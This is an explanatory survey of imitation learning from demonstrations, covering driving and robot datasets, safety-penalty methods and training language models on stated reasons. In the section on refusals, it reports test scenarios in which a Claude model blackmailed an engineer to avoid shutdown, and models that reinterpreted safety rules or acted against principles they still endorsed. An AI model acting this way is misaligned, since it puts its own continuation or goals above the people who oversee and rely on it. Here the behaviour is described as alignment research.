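Some records of bad behavior already exist, such as data from the recorders in crashed cars and footage of drivers running red lights. Several methods combine a small set of trajectories labeled as bad with a large unlabeled log of good and bad behavior. These methods don't need a reward signal or labels showing which moments were dangerous.

Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE*, published in 2023, subtract the bad behavior from the unlabeled log. Let $d^U$, $d^N$ and $d^P$ be the frequencies of each state and action in the unlabeled log, in the bad examples and in the good behavior the engineer wants to recover. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabeled log is bad, then

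$$d^U = (1-\alpha)\,d^P + \alpha\,d^N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^P = \frac{d^U-\alpha\,d^N}{1-\alpha}$$

$\alpha$ is unknown, so SafeDICE uses the largest value that leaves no frequency negative. Suppose drivers follow too closely in 10% of the unlabeled frames and in 50% of the bad ones. The largest possible $\alpha$ is then 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 times the bad frequencies removes close following and leaves only driving at a safe distance. This estimate of $\alpha$ is accurate if bad drivers often do something that good drivers almost never do. SafeDICE then trains the policy by cloning, with the data weighted to match the corrected frequencies.

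Unlike SafeDICE, *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) calculates an explicit cost, using a network trained to assign each state and action a value between 0 and 1. SafeMIL compares bags of many trajectories, or short pieces of them, because an unlabeled trajectory may also be bad, so comparing single trajectories could mislead the network. It trains the network to give a bag of known bad trajectories a higher average cost than a bag of unlabeled ones. If only 10% of the unlabeled trajectories are good, a bag of 32 contains at least one good trajectory with probability $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or about 97%. Cloning then gives less weight to costly trajectories. SafeMIL was safer than all its competitors on four of six simulated tasks, but on one of the others its excess cost was about eight times that of the best competitor.

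SafeDICE and SafeMIL only change how much each recorded action counts. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, also let the policy depart from the recorded actions. OSIL learns a cost $\tilde c$ by a similar ranking. If $C(\tau)$ is the total discounted cost of a trajectory, the model's probability that a bad trajectory $\tau_N$ is worse than an unlabeled one $\tau_U$ is

$$\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}}$$

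and training pushes this probability toward 1. Some unlabeled trajectories are as bad as the labeled ones, but the ranking only has to be right on average. A second network, $Q_{\tilde c}$, predicts the total cost of taking an action and then following the policy. The policy minimizes

$$-E\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big] + \alpha\,E\big[Q_{\tilde c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the weight on safety. The first term is ordinary cloning, and the second favors actions with a lower predicted cost.

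The tests covered six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three in which a small robot had to avoid hazards. With 50 bad trajectories per task, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times as safe on average as the best competing method, while still earning high rewards. It was about as safe as a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. SafeDICE did about as badly as plain cloning on most tasks, perhaps because it assumes that unlabeled trajectories are either safe or very unsafe.

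OSIL depends on the variety of its examples of bad behavior. On one task, Burnwal and colleagues cut the number of these examples from 50 to 20, 10 and then 5, and the policy became less safe each time. They warn that the agent may not learn to avoid an important kind of bad behavior if the examples don't include it.

The bad examples also had to complete the task. When Burnwal and colleagues used trajectories that were both unsafe and unsuccessful, no method learned a safe policy on either task they tried. They suggest that a few examples can't cover the many ways to fail at a task. A driver who arrives early by speeding may therefore be a more useful bad example than one who crashes through clumsiness.

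A careful expert provides neither kind of example, so both have to come from less careful people or from sources such as accident video and synthesized collisions.

### Failed runs without a cause

Another approach is to train on failed runs labeled as failures, then ask the policy for success when it is in use. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LEAF* with recordings from 31 simulated robot tasks, each with a hidden trap. In one task, a transparent lid covers a box, so a cube that the robot tries to lower into the box lands on the lid.

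Language-model agents produced the recordings by controlling a robot arm through software tools. Xie and colleagues used these recordings to train two smaller robot policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and DM0.5-MEM. They trained one version of each policy only on successful runs and the other on both successes and failures, with the text "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" added to the instruction. During the test, they gave the second version the success label. The table gives the number of task instances that each version solved within three attempts.

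| Policy | Training data | New instances (of 31) | Training instances (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, 30,000 steps | Successes | 5 | 14 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, 30,000 steps | Successes and failures | 3 | 5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, 50,000 steps | Successes | 7 | 13 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, 50,000 steps | Successes and failures | 2 | 10 |
| DM0.5-MEM | Successes | 6 | 14 |
| DM0.5-MEM | Successes and failures | 1 | 6 |

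Adding failures made the results worse in every comparison. The total amount of training was fixed, so the policies that were also trained on failures got less training on successes. Xie and colleagues did not test whether this caused the drop.

Amin and colleagues used a similar text label with good results, but they applied it to individual actions. In LEAF, all the control steps in a recording, about 2,000 on average, share one label. In a failed run with the transparent lid, the robot may have grasped and carried the cube perfectly, yet those steps are also labeled as failure. The level of labeling may not be the only reason for the difference in results, because the failures in Amin and colleagues' data came from the policy's own attempts, whereas LEAF's came from other agents.

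A failure by itself also rules out very little. If exactly one of 100 equally likely strategies works, learning that a particular one fails gives 0.014 bits of information, while learning which one works gives 6.6 bits. A demonstrated recovery is useful because it shows an action that works. Knowing the cause of a failure can help almost as much, because it can rule out many strategies at once.

Xie and colleagues tested how much it helps the language-model agents to know why an attempt failed. They gave new agents the record of a failed attempt and varied what else they told them. Revealing the hidden cause raised the success rate from 43% to 93% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 29% to 71% for GPT-6 Astra, about as much as explaining the repair did. Without the cause, the agents often attributed the failure to a slip and changed the speed or force of the same movement. On two tasks where the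 failure is hard to see, including the one with the transparent lid, telling Opus to check every goal condition raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when it was told the cause.

Failures without an explanation still helped these agents somewhat. On tasks where the scene resets after a failure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded within three attempts 86% of the time if it could remember its earlier attempts, and 62% of the time if a new agent made each attempt. For Opus, the rates were 79% and 58%. An agent that can reason about what it saw may work out part of the cause, but cloning with a label does not require the policy to reason this way.

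### Filtering software agents' traces

Similar questions arise for language-model agents that run commands on a computer. The survey *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven abilities that are visible in such agents' traces, including recovery, which involves diagnosing a failure, revising a hypothesis and trying again. The evidence is in the error messages, logs and test results that the agent reads between commands. A developer who trains a new model only on successful traces may remove some of this evidence, depending on how they define success.

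The task in LEAF was to control a robot, but GPT-6 Astra's 120 runs there show how the definition of a successful run affects which recoveries stay in the training data. The agent completed 8 runs without an error, repaired an error within the first attempt in 52, succeeded on a later attempt in 44, and never succeeded in 16. Keeping every successful first attempt would preserve the 52 repairs, while keeping only runs without errors would leave 8 runs and no repairs. If the developer keeps only the final, successful attempt from each of the 44 longer runs, the data will include the new strategy but not the failure that prompted it, so the agent will seem to have known about the problem from the start.

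When demonstrations include mistakes, a model trained to predict every step also learns to make them. A developer can avoid this by leaving the mistake in the model's input and training only on the steps that follow it. EgoRecovery's human recordings have a similar effect, since they begin after the failure.

In LEAF, training on successful runs alone worked better than adding whole failed runs. This does not settle whether errors and repairs are useful training data for software agents, because LEAF tested robot policies and did not test removing repairs from successful runs. A more direct experiment would train one agent on complete successful traces and another on the same traces with the errors and repairs cut out, then compare them on tasks where the obvious first approach fails.

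## Adding the expert's reasons to the demonstrations

The language-model agents in LEAF repaired failed attempts far more often once they knew the hidden cause. Successful actions have causes too, and the expert can often name them. On the mountain road, one remark from a driver ("I'm keeping away from the drop") would show which of two rules the driver was following, which 1,000 trips could not. Behavior cloning can't use the remark, because its loss compares only actions. To use reasons, engineers have to turn them into something a network can train on.

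### Where the expert looks

Eye movements are the cheapest signal of this kind, since the expert makes them anyway. *GABRIL* uses them against causal confusion. An eye tracker records where a player looks in each frame, and software draws a soft-edged spot around that point. It adds fainter, wider spots for the places the player looked at shortly before and after. Together the spots form a mask $g$, which is bright where the player was paying attention. The policy's image network yields a comparable map $\phi(o)$ of how active it is in each part of the image $o$. Training minimizes

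$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{BC}} + \frac{\lambda}{M}\, E\,\lVert \phi(o) - g \rVert^2$$

where $M$ is the number of pixels and $\lambda$ sets the weight on gaze. The first term is ordinary cloning, and the second penalizes activity in places the player ignored. The finished policy needs no eye tracker.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games. They also made a version of the data in which each image showed the player's previous action, as de Haan and colleagues had done. Gaze training improved on cloning by an average of 13.0% in the normal games and 27.1% in the altered ones. In Q\*bert, showing the previous action cut the cloned policy's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze training raised it to 5,840. In Road Runner, gaze training did not recover any of the lost score.

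OREO, a method that hides randomly chosen objects during training and uses no gaze, also gained 13.0% in the normal games but only 11.3% in the altered ones. Gaze therefore appears to help most when the image contains a strong false cue. In a driving simulator, gaze training raised the driving score by about 8% on both familiar and new routes.

Recording gaze does not add the states missing from the demonstrations. The researchers discarded every episode in which the player was distracted or performed poorly, so all the recorded drives were free of collisions. Gaze data also shows where the expert looked but not why. On the mountain road, the white line and the drop are so close together in the image that one glance could cover both.

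### What the teacher points out

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, let the teacher indicate the relevant objects directly. Their running example is a robot that learns to pick up a cup which always stands next to a bowl. Suppose the bowl is always 20 centimeters to the left of the cup. If $c$ and $b$ are their positions in centimeters, the robot can aim for

$$w\,c + (1-w)(b + 20)$$

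with any weight $w$, and every choice reproduces the demonstrations exactly. If somebody then moves the bowl by 10 centimeters, a robot with $w = 0.5$ misses the cup by 5.

In CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and names objects aloud while demonstrating. Training then has two phases:

1. Software blacks out everything in the images except the marked or named objects. A network learns to extract a few features from what remains. Some of these features must match the markers' positions, and the others can be anything that helps to predict the teacher's actions, such as whether a light is on.
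2. A second network learns to produce the same features from the full images, with the markers painted out. The robot uses this network in operation, so it needs neither markers nor speech.

Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, each person gave about 11 plain demonstrations on average, or about 9 with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues trained one policy on seven minutes of pooled plain demonstrations and another on seven minutes of pooled demonstrations with markers and speech. The policy trained with markers and speech succeeded in more than 77% of trials, compared with about 40% for the other, so the added information helped more than the extra demonstrations did. The test was small, with nine arrangements of the objects and three training runs.

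In a simulated task, the demonstrations showed a block only on the left or right side of a table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the center too, while every other method tested succeeded there less than 20% of the time. Some of this advantage came from better coverage, because CIVIL also trained on extra images of the block in random positions. These images were labeled with the block's location but had no demonstrated action, so plain cloning cannot use them. Such images could be valuable when demonstrations are dangerous. For example, someone could photograph the mountain road on foot from near the edge and mark the drop in each picture, without anybody driving there.

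The teacher's explanation can also do harm. If the teacher forgets to mention an object, the software blacks it out and the policy never learns to use it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest the robot could prompt the teacher during the demonstration.

Gaze and markers show which inputs matter, but not what rule the expert follows or what the expert values. A marker on the drop would be just as appropriate for a driver trying to reach it as for one trying to avoid it.

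### Refusals with more and less reasoning

Language models can learn from reasons stated in words. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic used such reasons to fix a gap in the training of its Claude models. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. Anthropic then tested the model as an autonomous agent with tools, in fictional scenarios where wrongdoing would serve its goals. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that where the safety training had no relevant examples, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about rogue AI.

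The researchers first tried demonstrating the right behavior by generating about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios and keeping only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. They then generated responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act transparently, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in every transcript, but it now discussed its ethics and values more often.

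| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Cutting each data set to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the improvement from 15% to 3% did not come from the number of examples.

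The last row is the most informative, because in these conversations the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defense should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant has no tools and nothing to gain, so a model could hardly learn to refuse blackmail by copying its actions. The advice data also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior, while training on scenarios like the test mostly improved the score on that test.

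The "reasoning" in these data sets is the explanation the assistant gives the user. Kutasov and colleagues turned off the separate thinking the model does before it answers.

### Documents that explain the demonstrations

Reasons can also come before the demonstrations. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on synthetic documents, such as articles and reports, that discuss its spec. They do this after general pretraining and before the model sees any demonstrations of the behavior.

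Their simplest experiment resembles the choice between the white line and the drop. The demonstrations are conversations in which the assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might value affordable or American things. Li and colleagues wrote a spec for each explanation and trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents about each spec. Both copies then trained on identical cheese conversations. Afterward, the copy trained on the affordability spec tended to prefer affordable options in art, transportation and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

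They also tested the method on scenarios like Anthropic's, in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. The spec discussed why fear of termination can distort judgment and why the end does not justify the means. The demonstrations were ordinary conversations with no tools.

The comparison method was the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. In this stage, a model trains on answers that follow the spec, together with the written reasoning that leads to them. The full technique adds reinforcement learning, which this comparison leaves out. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, later ran the same test on the models that Li and colleagues had released. The table gives both sets of measurements as percentages of misaligned behavior.

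| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines | Qwen3-32B, Li | Qwen3-32B, Baines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then demonstrations with written reasoning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

Baines and colleagues also trained their own versions of the last row and got 6% and 11%. The main result therefore holds outside the original team, at least on this test.

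### Better reasons or simply better answers

These results fit the idea that reasons resolve what actions leave ambiguous, but most of the experiments changed something else as well.

In the last step of preparing Anthropic's advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the company's principles better. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it could equally have improved the advice itself, its tone or its consistency. The plain refusals also included some reasons. In one published example, the assistant rejects sabotage because doing so would compromise its integrity. The drop from 15% to 3% is therefore a difference between responses with some reasoning and responses with more, probably better reasoning.

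A cleaner experiment would delete the explanations from the best transcripts and keep the decisions and scenarios the same. Another group could receive equally polished explanations unrelated to the decision. Kutasov and colleagues report neither comparison.

Li and colleagues tested the effects of reasons and detail separately by writing three specs around the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added specific rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misalignment. Explanations worked better than extra rules against one fault, in which the model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. For Qwen2.5, this appeared in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. So explanations seem to help a model apply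 a rule as its writers meant it, but spelling out more cases provides a large part of the overall benefit.

The benefit of documents about the spec also depends on the amount of demonstration data. With small amounts, adding the documents let Qwen3 reach the same result with about a tenth as many demonstrations with written reasoning. With up to 80,000 demonstrations, written reasoning alone did as well on Qwen3, and both methods came so close to zero that the test can't show any further difference. It's unclear whether this counts against reasons, because the demonstrations used alone also contained reasons.

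Broad improvement in behavior is not enough to show that a model has learned from reasons, because changes that add no explanation can also produce it. When Anthropic included descriptions of unused tools in its safety exercises, Claude improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also produced gains well beyond the training domains.

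### Replications

The cheese experiment has fared less well than the misalignment results. Documents praising affordable things might make a model favor affordable things whether or not it ever sees the cheese conversations. To show that the documents change what a model learns from the conversations, their effect has to be larger when the conversations follow. If $T$ measures how strongly a model holds the value, this means

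$$\big(T_{\text{documents, cheese}} - T_{\text{cheese}}\big) - \big(T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}}\big) > 0$$

Baines and colleagues calculated this quantity for both values in six models. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest effect of any model for American values and none for affordability. The team describes the effects as small and inconsistent, though they had to reconstruct parts of the method and trained each version only once.

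Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) applies similar methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on conversations that demonstrated the desired traits improved behavior on all four safety tests, and training on documents about the traits improved it on most. The documents took many weeks to get right, and early versions seriously damaged the model's other abilities.

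The coverage problem reappeared in data meant to teach a value. Google DeepMind wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and each example showed a sensible case of this. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?".

The least favorable result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). According to Baines and colleagues' summary, the documents' effects tended to disappear when the model later trained on reasoning, and the documents brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

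### Whether the stated reason guides the action

A model can repeat a reason without acting on it. Google DeepMind's early models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. In Anthropic's experiments, models that scored higher on open-ended questions about the company's principles blackmailed less, which suggests that a model's stated and actual values can change together. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

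Baines and colleagues tested the connection in a fictional world where an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs. One model trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which shares out work fairly and ignores cost. Another trained on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. Both then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the two rules lead to the same choice of crew. When the rules later called for different crews, each model usually followed the rule from its documents, as in the cheese experiment. The first followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

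The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with cases in which the clerk acted against the documents. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. The charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

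The 2% is a little misleading, because the other 98% of the assignments fit both rules. All 164 demonstrations that could distinguish between the rules contradicted the documents, so a learner that trusts actions over descriptions would be right to switch. The result is still a warning for human demonstrations, since an expert who states a rule and breaks it once in 50 decisions is probably not unusual.

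Before the replacement, the charter model followed the charter no matter how much more the charter's crew cost, as if the charter were a constraint. Afterward, it followed the charter less often as the price difference grew, as if breaking it carried only a penalty.

Writing out its reasoning did not guarantee that a model would choose by the rule either. In another experiment, a charter model trained by reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments wrote out its thinking before choosing a crew. It often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

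These experiments used simple invented tasks and mostly one training run per condition. AI companies may also have better methods than the public ones. For Qwen2.5 on the email-agent test, adding 2% contradictory demonstrations raised misalignment from 6% to 31%. Misalignment was 65% without the documents, so they still helped considerably.

The most important use of a careful expert's reasons would be to teach behavior that nobody can safely demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested a harmless version of this by demonstrating only five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents about the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Many of those documents contained worked examples of the two clauses, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced these with general descriptions of the same length.

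Demonstrating some rules can even make a model less likely to use the others. In another test, models read about an imaginary programming language and then saw programs that used four of its unusual rules. The largest model's use of those four rules rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of four rules it had only read about fell from 75% to 50%.

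## Driving logs

Drivers almost never write down their reasons, but cars record far more of what drivers do than any laboratory could. Companies that build self-driving cars therefore own huge collections of demonstrations, nearly all from people who were trying not to crash.

### Why recorded conflicts end safely

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives three reasons why standard driving data sets contain almost no collisions: dangerous events are rare on public roads, staging many of them would be too risky, and the drivers who record the data resolve most conflicts before they become accidents.

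The third reason applies even when a log contains a dangerous moment. For example, a van pulls out, the driver brakes, and the recording continues with the car undamaged.

Engineers then discard some of the recorded data, usually for good reasons. For example, Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a policy on 3.3 hours of automated driving in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Kieto kept a quarter-second window only if at least 60% of its frames had the same steering direction (left, right or straight). This makes the data easier to sort but removes some of the moments when the car begins to turn. These are moments of decision, as is the frame in which a pedestrian has just appeared and the brake light is still off.

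Tesla's selection of driving data has received the most press attention. Teslarati, an outlet that covers the company, reported that by early 2023 Tesla's driving network had analyzed 10 million video clips from the best drivers available. Elon Musk had told the employees reviewing the footage to train the network on things "a five-star Uber driver would do". The story seems to come from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, which describes the selection slightly differently. In the biography, reviewers graded how well a driver had handled a situation, which would mean Tesla selected good clips rather than good drivers.

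Excellent drivers prevent most failures, so the company would have few recordings of failures to recover. But if reviewers filtered out bad driving by ordinary customers, the company could use the rejected clips as labeled bad examples for methods such as SafeDICE or OSIL.

Other reports describe data selected by place and driver. Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself, influencers* (2024) reports that more than a dozen current and former employees told Business Insider that Tesla gave special attention to data from Musk's cars and those of well-known YouTubers. This would improve coverage of those drivers' routes and make the system look better in their videos than it is elsewhere. Musk has also written that only one mile in 10,000 is useful for training, according to Teslarati. This evidence is all second-hand, and most of the employees were anonymous.

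### ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, tested how well plain cloning could work with a large log. They had about 26 million examples of expert driving, or 60 days' worth. Their network takes a drawing of the scene from above, in which a separate perception system has marked the lanes, traffic lights and other road users, and outputs the car's path over the next two seconds.

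The cloned network followed lanes and stopped at red lights and stop signs. But on a narrow street with a parked car, it sometimes got stuck behind the car or drove into it. Bansal and colleagues made four changes:

- **Less history.** In half of the examples, they removed the car's past positions from the input, as a precaution against the copycat problem.
- **Disturbed paths.** They moved the car in a recorded example by up to half a meter in each direction and turned it by up to 60°, then fitted a smooth path back to the original route. This is much easier with a drawing than with the camera images that ALVINN's training had to shift.
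- **Penalties for bad outcomes.** Extra loss terms punish collisions, leaving the road and departing from the intended path.
- **Imitation dropout.** For a random half of the examples, they switched off the imitation loss, leaving only the other terms.

The collision penalty measures how much the car's predicted position overlaps with other objects:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,O(x,y)$$

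Here $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the drawing in pixels, $B(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the car covers pixel $(x,y)$, and $O(x,y)$ is 1 where another object is and 0 elsewhere. On the original log, this term soon becomes useless because no expert ever hit anything, so the overlap is close to zero once the network predicts roughly what the experts did. Some of the disturbed paths run into other cars, and on those the penalty remains useful for training.

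Bansal and colleagues compared the versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car approached a curve from a displaced position, the cloned network never got back to its lane. Training it on disturbed paths as well let it recover in the half of the cases with lower speeds, and the complete system recovered in all 20. With the parked car, every version except the complete one crashed about half the time. The complete system crashed in 10% of cases, some of which may have left too little time for any driver to avoid a crash. Its weakness was overconfident driving around slow vehicles, and it twice grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass one.

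The system also drove a real car. The engineers knew that two vehicles must not occupy the same place, so the system could learn about collisions without anyone having one. But the other vehicles in a disturbed example still follow their recorded paths, so the data don't show how another driver would react if the car drifted into their lane.

### Stopped cars that stay stopped

A log can also cause problems by overrepresenting some situations. CARLA100, a collection of 100 hours of simulated driving, stores ten frames per second. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, about 300 frames show it standing still, and only the last shows the driver starting to move. A policy that takes the car's speed as input and never accelerates from a standstill matches the driver in 299 of those frames, but it will stay stopped after the light turns green.

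Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, built CARLA100 and named this the inertia problem. They counted an episode as an inertia case if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of such episodes increased with more training data. The table shows results on empty streets, where the car had no traffic to wait for.

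| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours of data | Out of time | Success, 100 hours of data | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 97.3% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 2.3% |
| New town, familiar weather | 66.0% | 12.7% | 72.3% | 7.7% |
| New town and new weather | 90.7% | 4.0% | 55.3% | 42.0% |

In the last row, ten times as much data cut the success rate by more than a third, almost entirely because more cars failed to reach their goals in time. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the additional hours, which came from the same town and mostly repeated the same few behaviors. This finding calls for caution because more data helped in the second row and results varied a lot with the random numbers used in training.

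To address this, they trained the image network to estimate the car's speed as well. The network then has to extract signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free road ahead, and the policy depends less on the speedometer. With 10 hours of data, this raised success on empty streets in the new town and weather from 66% to 90%, though some cars still failed to restart. In dense traffic under the same conditions, success rose only from 13% to 24%.

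### Practice with a penalty for danger

Bansal and colleagues had suggested reinforcement learning in simulation as the next step. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, using more than 100,000 miles of Waymo's driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments.

To find danger that the drivers had prevented, they trained a classifier on 85,600 examples labeled by people. It predicted whether a segment would end in a collision or a near miss if one of Waymo's planning programs drove it in simulation. The classifier can therefore identify segments that a competent human drove without trouble but a machine might not. All the methods they compared did best when trained on the hardest 10% of segments. With only the hardest 1%, cloning got worse again, probably because too few examples were left.

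Their method, BC-SAC, looks for the policy that maximizes

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, E\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

where the first term is the discounted reward from practice in a simulator and the second is ordinary cloning on the log, with weight $\lambda$. The reward covers only safety, and imitation has to supply everything else about good driving. If $d$ is the distance in meters to the nearest vehicle and $e$ is how far the car is beyond the edge of the road (negative while it is still on the road), the reward is

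$$R = \min(d-1,\,0) + \mathrm{clip}(-1-e,\,-2,\,0)$$

where "clip" keeps the second part between −2 and 0. On an otherwise empty mountain road, a car two meters from the drop gets 0. Half a meter from the drop it gets −0.5, and a meter beyond the edge it gets −2. A policy that practices with this reward has a reason to steer away from the edge, which 1,000 trips by careful drivers could not give it. The reward would be the same if the edge bordered a lawn, however, and it depends on a map that shows where the road ends.

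The table gives the percentage of segments in which the vehicle collided or left the road, for policies trained on the hardest 10%. MGAIL is an imitation method that also trains in the simulator but gets no reward for safety. SAC uses that safety reward without imitation.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Distance covered, relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98.1% |
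| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 96.6% |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 87.6% |

On the hardest segments, practice without a safety reward lowered the failure rate by about 1.6 percentage points relative to cloning, and adding the reward lowered it by another 1.6. The log's missing states and missing consequences therefore seem to have contributed about equally to the failures, though this split is rough because the methods also differ in other ways. On the full range of segments, BC-SAC did no better than MGAIL.

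BC-SAC also covered less distance, which gave it fewer chances to collide. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress restored much of the distance with little loss of safety.

Another limitation is that the other cars in the simulation replay their recorded movements and do not react. A policy that slows down where the human did not may be hit from behind by a car that would have braked in reality. In a sample of 40 failures by BC-SAC, 15 were of this kind, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. These crashes make the policy look worse than it is. The simulator could also make a policy look better than it is, since other cars never swerve or brake unexpectedly in response to bad driving.

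### Prediction error and driving ability

An open-loop evaluation compares a policy's predictions with the expert's recorded actions. In a closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts and has to handle the results. Bansal and colleagues ran both on the same networks. On 10,000 recorded examples, the network trained by plain cloning predicted the expert's path more accurately than the complete system did, but it drove far worse. Wang and colleagues had found the same reversal in policies they trained in Grand Theft Auto.

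This is partly because most driving is uneventful. In Kieto's data, the expert brakes in only 2% of the windows, so a policy that never brakes would match the expert's braking in the other 98%. The flaw would appear only when the car had to stop for something.

Another reason is that a car's recent motion predicts its next few seconds quite well. NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, reduces this problem by simulating each proposed path for four seconds among recorded traffic and giving a score of zero for a collision. Yet *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 64.0 out of 100 for a small network that receives only the car's own state and no information about the road. Good planners score about 88. NAVSIM also falls between the two kinds of evaluation, because the policy chooses its path once and never has to correct it.

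A policy with low prediction error can also drive well. Kieto's policy, trained by plain cloning, predicted the steering closely and then drove for hours in closed loop without a collision, including on routes it had not trained on. But its car was the only one on the road, the simulator supplied the car's exact position in the lane, and the training images included route markers drawn on the street. These are Kieto's observations, not a controlled test. They suggest that cloning can be enough for keeping to an empty road, where a small mistake does little harm and no other drivers have to react.

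### Where the practice takes place

Closed-loop training needs a world in which the policy can make mistakes, and the choice of world determines which mistakes it can learn from.

In an ordinary simulator, engineers can choose the situations. A driver who always keeps a large distance from other cars might never be cut off on the road, but engineers can make this happen in simulation. *Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning* (Shah, DeCastro and colleagues, 2023) sorts simulated drives by which rules the driver broke. Two rules, such as no collisions and no speeding, give four groups. The paper's algorithm looks for situations in which the learner and the expert end up in different groups and then records the expert there, whereas DAgger does not choose the situations.

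Comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, trains its policy in simulators built from its driving records. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan, Hotz et al., 2025) describes two of them. One shifts recorded images to show the view from wherever the policy has steered the car. The other generates new images with a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen after a given action. In both, the policy trains on the results of its own steering. The company has used the resulting policies on real roads.

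Self-play uses no human demonstrations, so the lack of failures in careful experts' driving doesn't limit it. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple had copies of one policy drive together on simulated roads for 1.6 billion kilometers. Early copies crashed constantly, so collisions were as easy to collect as safe trips. The final policy averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents and also did well on benchmarks that use recorded human traffic. But engineers still have to define good driving, and the simulator has to accurately model what happens when vehicles are on a collision course at speed, where there is little data to check it against.

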